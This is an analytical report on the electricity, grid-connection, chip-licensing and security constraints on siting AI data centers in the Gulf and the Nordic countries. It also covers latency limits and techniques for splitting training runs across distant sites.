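Heat makes the Gulf's energy less useful to data centers. Air conditioning pushes electricity demand to its peak on the same afternoons when data centers need the most cooling. Many power plants have spare capacity in winter, but a cluster that runs all year also needs power in August. If a site in Abu Dhabi had a peak PUE of 1.4 and a site in northern Norway had one of 1.15, a 1,000 MW connection would support 714 MW of IT power in Abu Dhabi and 870 MW in Norway.

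Evaporating water saves electricity on cooling, but the Gulf gets much of its fresh water by desalinating seawater. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone takes about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day. Desalinating that much at 3.5 kWh per cubic meter takes about 5 MW, which adds little to the site's power demand. However, someone has to build the desalination plant and the pipes, and the site stops if they fail. Sealed cooling loops avoid most of the water use but need more electricity on hot days.

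Norway gets around nine tenths of its electricity from hydropower. Sweden combines hydropower, nuclear and wind, Finland relies mainly on nuclear and wind, and Denmark gets more of its electricity from wind than from any other source. Water stored behind a dam can generate power on a still winter evening, so hydropower is much more dependable from hour to hour than solar. Hydropower produces less in dry years, though, and a data center's demand does not fall to match.

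A gigawatt is a large load for countries this small. Nscale, a London company whose largest shareholder is the Norwegian firm Aker, wants to build up to 1 GW of capacity at Hemnes, in the northern county of Nordland. In its applications for another site, Nscale assumed that each megawatt would consume 6.9 GWh a year, or 79 percent of full load. At that rate, Viseth calculates, the Hemnes site could use 6.9 TWh a year, as much as 440,000 average Norwegian households. That is about 5 percent of Norway's total consumption.

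### State utilities and price zones

In Abu Dhabi, EWEC plans and buys nearly all the power, and other state-controlled companies own the grid. The government can order a power plant and its transmission lines as a single project, without the disputes over routes and costs that delay new lines in the United States. In February 2025, for example, EWEC and the utility TAQA announced a gas turbine plant of about 1 GW and new grid infrastructure alongside the solar and battery project.

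Gulf utilities face the same waits for turbines and transformers as utilities elsewhere. Large plants are slow to build even with strong state support. Barakah's fourth reactor opened in 2024, 12 years after construction of the plant began.

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Running steadily at 5 GW, it would use 43.8 TWh a year. The country would need several large new power plants, regardless of how it uses its existing ones.

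The Nordic countries share a power market in which no single buyer decides what to build. A daily auction sets one price per trading period in each of twelve zones: five in Norway, four in Sweden, two in Denmark and one in Finland. Under the N−1 rule, grid operators limit how much power can flow between zones. Neighboring zones have the same price unless the flow between them reaches that limit.

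Suppose a northern zone has 4,000 MW of hydropower and wind available at €10 per megawatt-hour. It needs 1,500 MW itself, and the lines to the south can carry another 1,500 MW. That leaves 1,000 MW that nobody can use, so the northern price stays at €10. The southern zone has to run more expensive plants to meet the rest of its demand, so its price is €60.

A 1,000 MW data center in the north could use the trapped power without affecting the south. A second would take 1,000 MW that would otherwise flow south, and southern customers would have to replace it with power costing €60 or more. Northern surplus is therefore cheap only for the first few large users, and later ones raise prices hundreds of miles away.

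Sweden and Norway both have grid bottlenecks between north and south. Most Swedish hydropower is in the north, while most people and industry are in the south, where six reactors have closed since 1999. The lines from northern into central Sweden can carry about 7,300 MW at most. In Norway, the southwestern zone has cables to Germany and Britain, which tie its prices to theirs. Wholesale power there cost roughly twice as much in 2024 as in Norway's northernmost zone.

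Choosing a northern site saves relatively little money. If Hemnes paid €25 less per megawatt-hour than a southern site, it would save about €170 million a year, or about 2 percent of what cloud companies earn from a gigawatt.

### American licenses for Gulf chips

Since October 2023, American rules have required an export license for the most advanced AI chips sent to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that Chinese companies or the Chinese military could obtain the chips or use them remotely. American firms design nearly all the chips that the leading AI companies outside China use. A Gulf government can therefore finish a data center, along with its power plant and substation, and still be unable to fill it with chips.

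The UAE and US governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025 as part of a wider technology agreement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest of its kind outside the United States. In return for access to AI chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers for Stargate, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

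The licenses came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42, the Emirati company that leads the campus, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each chip is rated at about 1,400 watts. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74, each company's allotment accounts for up to about 85 MW of IT power. A gigawatt would take about 410,000 chips.

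G42's allowance doesn't limit the whole campus, because American cloud companies can apply for their own licenses. But every large expansion depends on a US government decision, and the government can use the licenses to demand security measures, investment or reduced ties to China. It could also delay a project that already has all the electricity it needs. The 2023 rule did not cover the Nordic countries, which gives them an advantage unrelated to energy.

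### How Nordic operators ration connections

On 9 November 2026 Statnett, which runs Norway's transmission grid, stopped reserving capacity for new data centers until 1 August 2027 at the latest. Evertiq's *Norge stoppar ytterligare datacenter från att ansluta till elnätet* (2026) gives its figures:

| Norwegian data centers | MW |
|---|---|
| Connected | 800 |
| Capacity reserved | 4,200 |
| In the queue | 9,100 |
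| Further requests | 18,000 |

The total, 32,100 MW, is well above the country's maximum demand of just over 25,000 MW. But Statnett justified the pause mainly on grounds of grid stability. It is worried about software-controlled loads that change quickly and react badly to disturbances, which have also caused problems for grids in Virginia and Texas. During the pause it will write rules on when a site may disconnect and how fast its demand may change. Norway's energy regulator has to approve the rules.

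Data centers can still connect if Statnett has already approved their technical design, and it may make exceptions for small sites and those about to open. But the pause also affects many projects that had already reserved capacity. According to Sævold's *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (2026), only 6 of the 24 reservations due before 1 August can proceed as normal. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) reports that Statnett has also paused applications to connect directly to its 420,000-volt lines, the natural choice for a gigawatt site.

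The industry argues that much of the queue isn't real. In *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (Valle, 2026), the head of its trade association points out that joining costs nothing, and a report estimates that the capacity already reserved could cover most of the sector's growth. Writing for the employers' federation NHO, Strandskog (2026) says in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* that readiness tests and a queue fee could clear the queue within months. He is probably right that a fee would drive out speculators, as the security deposits in Texas are meant to do, but Statnett would still not know how the remaining sites will behave when the voltage dips.

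The other Nordic operators ration grid capacity differently. Finland's Fingrid reserves capacity only when a customer signs a connection agreement. Its grid has more room for large users near the wind farms in the west and north than around Helsinki. In much of central and southern Sweden, new users have to wait until Svenska kraftnät strengthens the national grid, and some accept conditional connections in the meantime. The problem there dates back to at least 2019, when the bakery company Pågen struggled to get enough power to expand in Malmö.

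Denmark's Energinet offers limited grid access, a non-firm connection with lower charges. *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the Danish government wants to go further and give data centers lower priority than other users when capacity is scarce.

### Prices, taxes and other industries

Ranking customers is a political choice, and Norway's government changed its position on it within months. In June, Solberg reports, energy minister Terje Aasland rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first. In August, the then digitalization minister rejected a licensing system for data centers, arguing that it would add bureaucracy and discourage investment, according to Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026).

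On the day of Statnett's pause, the government announced that it aimed to introduce one after all (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). The new digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, wants data centers that do more for society, for example by meeting Norway's own need for AI computing. Evertiq cites a Norwegian report that found that the sector has few permanent jobs and that foreign owners hold about 90 percent of its capacity.

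Data centers do compete with other industries for power, at least locally. In 2023 the ammunition maker Nammo complained that it might be unable to expand its factory at Raufoss because a data center for TikTok at nearby Hamar had taken the region's spare power. Viseth recounts that a Hamar politician defended voting for the site by arguing that if Hamar had refused, it might have gone to Raufoss, and the grid would have been just as full. Nscale makes the same argument about Hemnes, warning that the benefits could go to Sweden if Norway leaves the capacity unused.

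Each municipality or country has a reason to approve data centers before its neighbor does, even if together they would prefer fewer. After the pause, the head of the trade association warned in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026) that companies would build in other countries if the measures hurt them. Breivik (2026), in *Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene*, urges the government to make good use of the pause.

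Electricity prices were already a sensitive subject. Norway's Centre Party left the government in January 2025 in a dispute over European energy rules, and later that year the state began offering households a fixed price. In 2024, Sweden refused to approve a new cable to Germany, arguing that it could raise prices in the south. Viseth notes that many Norwegians who oppose wind farms also oppose data centers because they fear the demand will bring more turbines.

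Tax breaks for data centers have also become harder to defend. Sweden ended its reduced electricity tax for them in July 2023. Finland's government decided in 2025 to raise their rate from 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the standard rate of about 2.24 cents, starting in July 2026. A site that uses 6.9 TWh a year would pay about €150 million more in tax annually, nearly as much as Hemnes would save by paying €25 less per megawatt-hour.

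### Abu Dhabi and the Iran war

The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Construction began in 2025. The $30 billion cost matches Epoch AI's estimate for a typical gigawatt of facility power. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still reported that the first 200 MW was expected to operate that year.

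War broke out in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

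No report says the attacks damaged Stargate UAE itself. According to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, work on the campus continued after the companies took measures to protect their staff at the height of the war. But The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread the other 4 GW over several sites around the country, instead of building one campus of 10 square miles. They are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and they might put the most sensitive systems inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and it reviews the details continuously.

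Splitting the 5 GW equally among five sites would limit the loss from an attack on one of them to a fifth of the computing. But each site needs its own substation, lines and cooling, and some of the safest places, such as the mountains of the northeast, may be far from strong transmission lines. Underground halls would still need lines and cooling equipment above ground, which is partly why the redesign is likely to include more backup power and cooling.

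Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take. The first gigawatt seems likely to go ahead with extra protection, but the timing of the rest is much less certain than it was in 2025. The war has also weakened the Gulf's long-standing reputation as a safe place for foreign investment, and low electricity prices can't easily restore it.

### Humain's plans and contracts

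Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, plans more than 6 GW of data centers but has started work on much less. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the company considered itself on schedule despite the war.

Humain and the Saudi company DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW at Oxagon, an industrial zone on Neom's Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt hopes to shorten the construction time for its $1 billion data center at Neom and sell computing abroad. The cloud company Nebius has signed up as the first customer for Humain's Neom campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

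Other projects are at earlier stages. In October, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was still seeking a builder for a site that could later grow to 200 MW. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company has chosen a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, but only for early contractor involvement, in which a builder helps with the design before the two sides settle the full price and scope.

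Humain's expanded agreement with Nvidia covers 84 MW of computing, including 50 MW for an undisclosed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 84 MW is about 1.4 percent of 6 GW.

The sites will need new grid connections, and the state is helping to finance them in advance. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a government infrastructure fund agreed in November to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million of this is for about 25 MW of chips, and up to $373 million is for substations, lines and connections that could serve 1 GW.

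The second loan is less than 1 percent of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates a data center with a gigawatt of server power would cost. The first loan is about $12 million per megawatt, or about 40 percent of the $30 million per megawatt that Epoch estimates for computing hardware, so Humain will need other funding even for those 25 MW.

State funding is also limited. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is seeking outside investors and preparing to sell shares as the kingdom restrains its spending. Hancock also suggests that the company may have difficulty finding customers and deciding which projects to build first. Saudi Arabia may eventually be able to supply 6 GW of electricity, but it has not yet shown that it can get the chips and customers to use it.

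### Narvik, Strängnäs and Hamina

Stargate Norway is at Kvandal, near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, where hydropower is plentiful and transmission capacity to the south is limited. When OpenAI announced the project with Nscale and Aker in July 2025, the partners planned 230 MW of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with a possible later expansion of 290 MW. Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion contract for computing at Narvik that September.

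The schedule has since slipped. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that by September 2026 the builder Hent had contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and had started work, with completion planned for 2027. Fenstad names OpenAI as a customer. Another Nscale site in northern Norway, at Glomfjord, was six months late in October, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Across all its sites, only about 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs Nscale had under contract were active at the end of August.

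Grid capacity is harder to get in Hemnes. The local queue is already full, and Nscale can get the capacity it needs only if other projects drop out, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026). The company had hoped to start building the first 250 MW in 2027. Nscale can't reserve capacity there before the pause ends unless Statnett makes an exception.

The largest Swedish plan is for Strängnäs, west of Stockholm, rather than the north. In June 2025 the Canadian investment firm Brookfield announced an AI data center there of up to 750 MW, at a cost of 95 billion kronor. The site is in the central price zone, where electricity costs more than it does north of the country's main grid bottleneck. Brookfield expected the whole project to take 10 to 15 years.

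In Finland, Google has run a data center at Hamina since 2011, and in 2024 it announced a further €1 billion investment there. The data center occupies a former paper mill on the south coast and uses seawater for cooling. The mill came with infrastructure that Google would have had to build at a new site. In 2024 Google also bought about 1,400 hectares of land farther north, at Kajaani and Muhos, which gives it the option to build there without committing it to do so.

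### Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt

Europe's older data center hubs grew up around customers and internet exchanges, and three of the biggest have run short of grid capacity:

| Hub | First restriction | Terms since then |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | In early 2022 the grid operator EirGrid indicated that it would take on no new data centers in the area until about 2028 | Since December 2025, new sites must bring their own generation or storage and add renewable supply |
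| Amsterdam | In July 2019 the city and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers for a year | Both reopened limited zones in 2020, but Amsterdam later closed again to most new projects |
| Frankfurt | In 2022 the city confined new data centers to certain districts | Building can continue in those districts, but large new connections may have to wait until the 2030s |

Ireland's restrictions followed very fast growth in data centers' electricity use. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reports that data centers used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, and that contracts already signed could raise the share to 31 percent by 2034. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, project that data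 centers could use nearly half of Ireland's generation by 2030, a forecast based partly on a language model's analysis of company reports, policy documents and news. The 31 percent figure is the better guide because it comes from the Irish regulator and rests on actual contracts.

Ireland requires a data center that asks for 100 MW to provide 100 MW of generation or storage, on the site or nearby. At the earlier prices for gas turbines, that would cost $170 million to $200 million, excluding spares. After a transition of several years, the developer must also match at least 80 percent of its annual use with new Irish renewable power. Grid operators still consider whether the location is congested, so a developer can meet all these conditions and still be refused a connection in Dublin.

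The Dutch government added national limits to the local ones. In February 2022 it temporarily blocked new data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and draw 70 MW or more, and since 2024 it has allowed them in only two areas, both in the north. Grid operators can also move projects such as hospitals, schools and housing ahead of others in the queue, but ordinary data centers don't qualify. Germany has focused more on efficiency. Under a 2023 law, data centers that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 and reuse at least 10 percent of their energy, for example by heating homes.

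None of the three has restored open access. Of these rules, only Ireland's require new data centers to provide enough generation or storage to help with a shortage, a requirement that may be the most useful model for other small grids.

### How far projects have moved north

Some of the demand these hubs turned away has probably gone to the Nordic countries, but it is hard to tell how much, because a company refused in Dublin can also build in Spain, Poland or another part of Ireland. Moving to the far north also isn't new, since Meta opened a large data center at Luleå in northern Sweden in 2013.

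Viseth found that Nscale had applied for 1,800 MW of grid capacity in Norway, all of it in the northern county of Nordland, and that Google had applied for 1,440 MW on top of the 126 MW it already had. The Norwegian company Bulk had requested 1,120 MW, but more than half of that is for Vennesla, near the south coast and a subsea data cable that Bulk owns. Google's existing site at Skien and TikTok's at Hamar are also in southern Norway, where power costs more than in the north.

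The data centers connected in Norway have about 800 MW of capacity in total, roughly half the estimated facility power of Colossus 2. Nscale has made one of its biggest commitments in West Virginia, where it is building a data center with its own gas plant that it expects to open in late 2027. Fenstad reports that a large technology company, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, will pay $45 billion over six years for computing there.

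Developers have moved toward the Nordic countries, but much less toward the far north, where power is cheap. Most of the capacity proposed there is still at the application stage. Narvik is the main exception, with a tenth of a gigawatt now under construction.

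## Moving the computation instead of the electricity

The power lines out of northern Norway have limited capacity, but a data center at Narvik can send its output to London over fiber-optic cable in a few hundredths of a second. A company that can't get a gigawatt of power near its users can therefore build where power is available and send them the results.

Fiber is far cheaper to lay than a high-voltage line. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* put the cost of burying a cable with 120 fiber pairs at about $60,000 per kilometer. The lines that carry West Texas wind power to the state's cities cost about $1.2 million per kilometer.

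Text also needs very little network capacity. At 0.6 watt-hours per chatbot reply, a gigawatt is enough for about 460,000 replies a second. At 5 kilobytes each, those replies need about 19 gigabits per second (Gbps), and a single channel in a modern fiber carries 800 Gbps. Qu and colleagues estimate that sending data takes about 0.06 kWh per gigabyte, so sending a reply takes about a two-thousandth of the energy used to produce it. Images and video involve much more data.

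### Three kinds of mobility

Computing can move in three ways:

- **Choosing a site:** a company builds a new data center where electricity is available.
- **Splitting a training run:** several distant sites work on one model at the same time.
- **Shifting finished models:** a company copies a trained model to other data centers and sends users' requests to whichever has room.

Choosing where to build is the only way of moving computation that adds capacity, because it brings new chips to power that no data center was using. Splitting a training run adds no megawatts, but it lets a company use several sites that would each be too small for the whole run.

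A finished model is the easiest thing to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10 Gbps link can copy in about 13 minutes. But the destination must already have the chips and electricity to run it. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, passing requests among three sites raised the capacity the grid could host by only 5 percent.

### A global siting model

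An October 2026 study by Qu and colleagues modeled where data centers could go, starting from 12,445 existing clusters of data centers and four IEA forecasts of demand in 2030. They estimated the cost of building in more than 4,000 regions, with either grid power or on-site generation, accounting for land, water, climate, fiber and the cost of borrowing.

An optimization program decides where the new capacity goes. It minimizes:

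total annual cost + penalty × capacity left without a connection

The program must also balance supply and demand every hour, within the limits of a network of more than 240,000 transmission lines. Qu and colleagues ran it for 36 scenarios, combining the four demand forecasts with nine climate policies.

If companies could only expand the energy supply around existing hubs, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Letting them build elsewhere and serve users over fiber would bring more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online, leaving less than 1 percent of the total waiting.

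Nearly 90 percent of the capacity that moves comes from the United States and Europe. If demand grows slowly, 44.8 percent of the moving capacity leaves the United States, 14.3 percent leaves Britain and 9.4 percent leaves France. Canada receives 46.7 percent, Norway 17.8 percent, Sweden 4.9 percent and Finland 3.8 percent. If demand grows quickly, the best Canadian and Nordic locations fill up. Canada's share falls to 29.3 percent, and the Middle East receives more than 40 percent of the capacity that leaves Europe.

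Relocation also cuts construction costs. In the slow-growth scenario, they are $9.60 per watt of IT capacity with relocation, 46 percent less than the $17.70 for building power plants beside data centers in the existing hubs. These figures exclude computing hardware, which Epoch AI estimates at about $30 per watt. With hardware included, the saving is about 17 percent.

Relocation would avoid 34 to 67 GW of new transmission capacity. It would also cut the new data centers' annual carbon dioxide emissions from 185 million to 115 million tonnes, including 13 million tonnes from sending the data. But some moves, such as those from Europe to North Africa, would increase emissions.

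### What the model leaves out

The result for Canada is the least certain. The model includes the internal transmission lines of 24 countries, among them the United States, Britain and Norway, but represents every other country, including Canada, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as a single point. A Canadian dam with 3 GW to spare therefore counts as 3 GW available anywhere in Canada, even if the line from the dam can carry only 1 GW more. Because the model leaves out such bottlenecks within Canada, it probably overstates how much of the delay Canada could relieve.

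A model that includes the lines can also give unrealistic results. This one includes Norway's lines but not the concerns about grid stability that led to Statnett's pause a month after the study appeared.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for energy security or data security. They added a country-risk premium to the cost of borrowing, which reflects some political risk, but it can't represent a refusal by the US government to license chips for the Gulf. The model also limits on-site power plants by land, water and access to gas, but not by the wait for turbines and transformers, even though a 2030 opening date leaves little time for that wait.

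The study assumes that undersea cables have enough spare capacity. This is reasonable for most routes, since operators currently use only about half of their installed capacity. But Qu and colleagues found that a few routes, including one in the Caribbean, could fill up if users send a lot of images and video.

Companies have so far chosen different locations from those in the model, where a planner can build anywhere in the world. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 GW of AI-oriented data center capacity in 2024, or 67 percent. Published plans would raise the world total to 48.5 GW by 2030, with 81 percent in three countries. Texas alone would have 12.1 GW, nearly as much as the world had in 2024.

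Companies are already moving computation away from users, but mostly within the same few countries. Chen and colleagues found that developers used to spread data centers out to be near customers and now concentrate AI sites in clusters. Abilene and New Carlisle are far from the largest groups of users.

### How far away a data center can be

For work that needs a prompt response, Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds (ms) for a request to reach the data center and the answer to come back. Light in a fiber takes about 0.010 ms per kilometer for the round trip. Cables don't run in straight lines, so the model multiplies the distance by 1.2, and it adds 5 ms for processing. For a distance of d kilometers:

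0.010 × 1.2 × d + 5 ≤ 100

d ≤ 95 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 7,900 km

The same rule gives these delays between some cities and possible sites:

| Route | Approximate distance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| London to Narvik | 2,100 km | 30 ms |
| London to Abu Dhabi | 5,500 km | 71 ms |
| New York to Narvik | 5,900 km | 76 ms |
| New York to Abu Dhabi | 11,000 km | 137 ms |

The Gulf can therefore serve Europe within the limit, but not the American east coast. Cables may be much longer than the straight-line distance, especially if they go around a continent. If the cable were twice as long, the limit would fall to 4,750 km and Abu Dhabi could no longer serve London.

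Most AI work can tolerate these delays. A chatbot often takes seconds to produce the first word of its answer, as Epoch AI points out, so users would hardly notice another 76 ms. An AI agent running in Narvik that fetched files 500 times from a computer in New York would lose 38 seconds, which matters little in an hour-long task. No user is waiting during training. Spoken conversation is more sensitive to delay, and remote control of a robot may not work over such distances.

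Qu and colleagues assume that 25 percent of AI work can wait or run anywhere in the world, 70 percent can run anywhere within the 100 ms latency limit, and 5 percent has to stay near the user. Cutting the limit to 50 ms reduces the range to 3,750 km, but the share of capacity still delayed rises by only about 3 percent. This is probably because the most important moves are short, from the United States to Canada and from western Europe to the Nordic countries.

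### What sites exchange during training

A distant site can run a whole training job by itself, but splitting one job among several sites is harder because the sites have to keep exchanging results.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls a training run "distributed" if one organization coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if several parties contribute computers. Epoch AI calls both decentralized. The large AI companies are mainly interested in linking sites they control.

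The simplest way to split a run is to give every site a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. In each step, a site works through its share and calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for every parameter. The sites combine their gradients, make the same corrections to every copy and start the next step. The exchange takes:

time = size of the gradient ÷ bandwidth + travel time through the fiber

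Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. The sites could exchange corrections less often if each step used more data, but beyond a certain amount, extra data hardly improves the corrections.

### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

Epoch AI tested the idea on a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States and linked by 4,800 km of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient, at 16 bits per parameter, would be about 1,150 terabits. A 100-day run would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. The analysts wanted each gradient exchange between sites to lengthen a step by no more than 5 percent, or about a quarter of a second.

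That requires 6,000 terabits per second (Tbps) between neighboring sites. With slower links, the chips would spend much of their time waiting:

| Bandwidth | Comparable link | Time to send the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 Tbps | Epoch AI's proposed network | 0.19 seconds |
| 200 Tbps | A large transatlantic cable | 5.8 seconds |
| 0.01 Tbps | A business internet connection | 32 hours |

The transatlantic cable would more than double the time each step takes. Distance adds much less time. The 4,800 km of fiber add only 0.024 seconds, and even a loop as long as the equator would add 0.2 seconds.

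The network would cost about $410 million: $290 million for the cable and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips. The cost estimate is persuasive, but getting permits for cables through many states could take a long time.

The electricity supply is a weaker part of the argument. Epoch AI chose sites beside 23 gas plants that each had about 300 to 800 MW of unused capacity on average. One plant in Maryland produced only 2 percent of what it could in a year. Such plants are idle because they exist to cover the highest peaks in demand. Most of the 23 are in PJM's territory, and PJM already counts on plants like these when it calculates its shortfall. Clusters there could use the power for most of the year, but they would have to cut back during peaks or bring their own supply. Epoch AI itself doubts that these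 particular plants would be available.

Splitting a run has other drawbacks. Long links can fail, the software is more complicated, and each site needs its own permits and workers. A future training method might also need more communication than the links can handle, while a single campus could probably run it. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to build the largest single sites they could and split runs only when they had no better option.

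### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers can also reduce the amount of data that sites exchange. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the change in its parameters. If the sites exchange every 24 steps instead of every step, they send about a twenty-fourth as much data.

A newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also avoids most of the waiting. It divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step while the chips keep working. A central program merges whichever copies arrive in time. If a site fails, the others carry on, and the failed site collects an up-to-date copy when it returns.

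Google used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of connection. The method is faster because it sends the model one piece at a time, and the chips don't have to stop during each transfer. At 16 bits per parameter, the whole model is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps, while one piece takes 1.6 seconds.

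In tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well with this method as with conventional training. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent breakdowns, eight separate groups of chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a single group whose chips all had to stay synchronized.

Because sites can leave and rejoin, the method may also suit non-firm grid connections. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated adding computers that were available for only part of each day. When the additions temporarily quadrupled the computing power, training time fell by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for the conventional method. A cluster that lost power on a hot afternoon could drop out without stopping the run, though the researchers didn't test an actual power cut.

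The tests are much smaller than a frontier training run. Epoch AI's hypothetical model is 6,000 times as large as the one Google trained across regions. If the method worked as well at that size, sending a twenty-fourth of the model every 4.8 seconds would take about 10 Tbps, which a modern undersea cable could carry. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes another variation, notes that the original DiLoCo still needs a lot of bandwidth whenever its sites synchronize and handles slow or failed machines poorly. The paper's own tests went only up to about a billion parameters.

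### The sites that companies have linked

Google has trained across sites for years. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that the company had used several data centers for its first Gemini model, but not how many or how far apart they were. Epoch AI believes that Gemini 2.5 was trained in a few neighboring buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

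The best-known long link is between Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which the company connected in November 2025. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft said large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space at any one facility. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had spread the sites over several regions to get enough electricity.

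Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's cost estimate for a 10 GW network, but Microsoft's cables probably serve many other data centers too. Microsoft also uses the network to give different jobs to different sites, and its announcement did not describe any training run that had used more than one site.

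Smaller companies can now buy similar connections. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of leased fiber, so customers can use them as one cluster.

*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were developing equipment to link clusters across regions. A cluster of 100,000 chips is large for one building but not for one campus. At 1,400 watts each, the chips alone need 140 MW. Applying Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74 for the equipment around them gives about 244 MW of IT power. The Abilene campus has more than three times that in eight buildings.

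### How far splitting a run helps

Splitting a training run across sites makes it possible to train a frontier model without a gigawatt of power in one place. Three sites of 350 MW could do the work of a single 1,050 MW site, and they would be easier to place. In their model of the Texas grid, Kim and colleagues found far fewer suitable places for a 2 GW site than for a 1 GW one. The three sites together would still need the same number of power plants, and more substations. Each would also be a large load, and Epoch AI notes that connection requests above 200 MW were already taking more than 55 months.

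So far, companies seem more interested in linking very large sites than in replacing them with small ones. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes splitting a 10 GW run into ten blocks of about a gigawatt each. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to have 2,263 MW of IT power. Meta is also still building at this scale, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) credits the first phase of the gigawatt-scale Prometheus cluster with making Meta's latest models possible. If the largest runs reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030, splitting them will probably be necessary, but a gigawatt site will still be useful as one of the parts.

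So far, companies have linked large sites only within a single country. Google's four regions and Microsoft's two sites are all in the United States. Smaller groups have trained models across borders. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet on machines in several countries, but that run was far below frontier scale.

Undersea cables are still too slow for conventional training of the largest models across an ocean, but land borders don't pose this problem. An American company could link sites in Ohio and Ontario with the same kind of buried fiber it would use between Ohio and Indiana. If companies keep their training runs within their own country, the reasons are probably more legal and commercial than technical.

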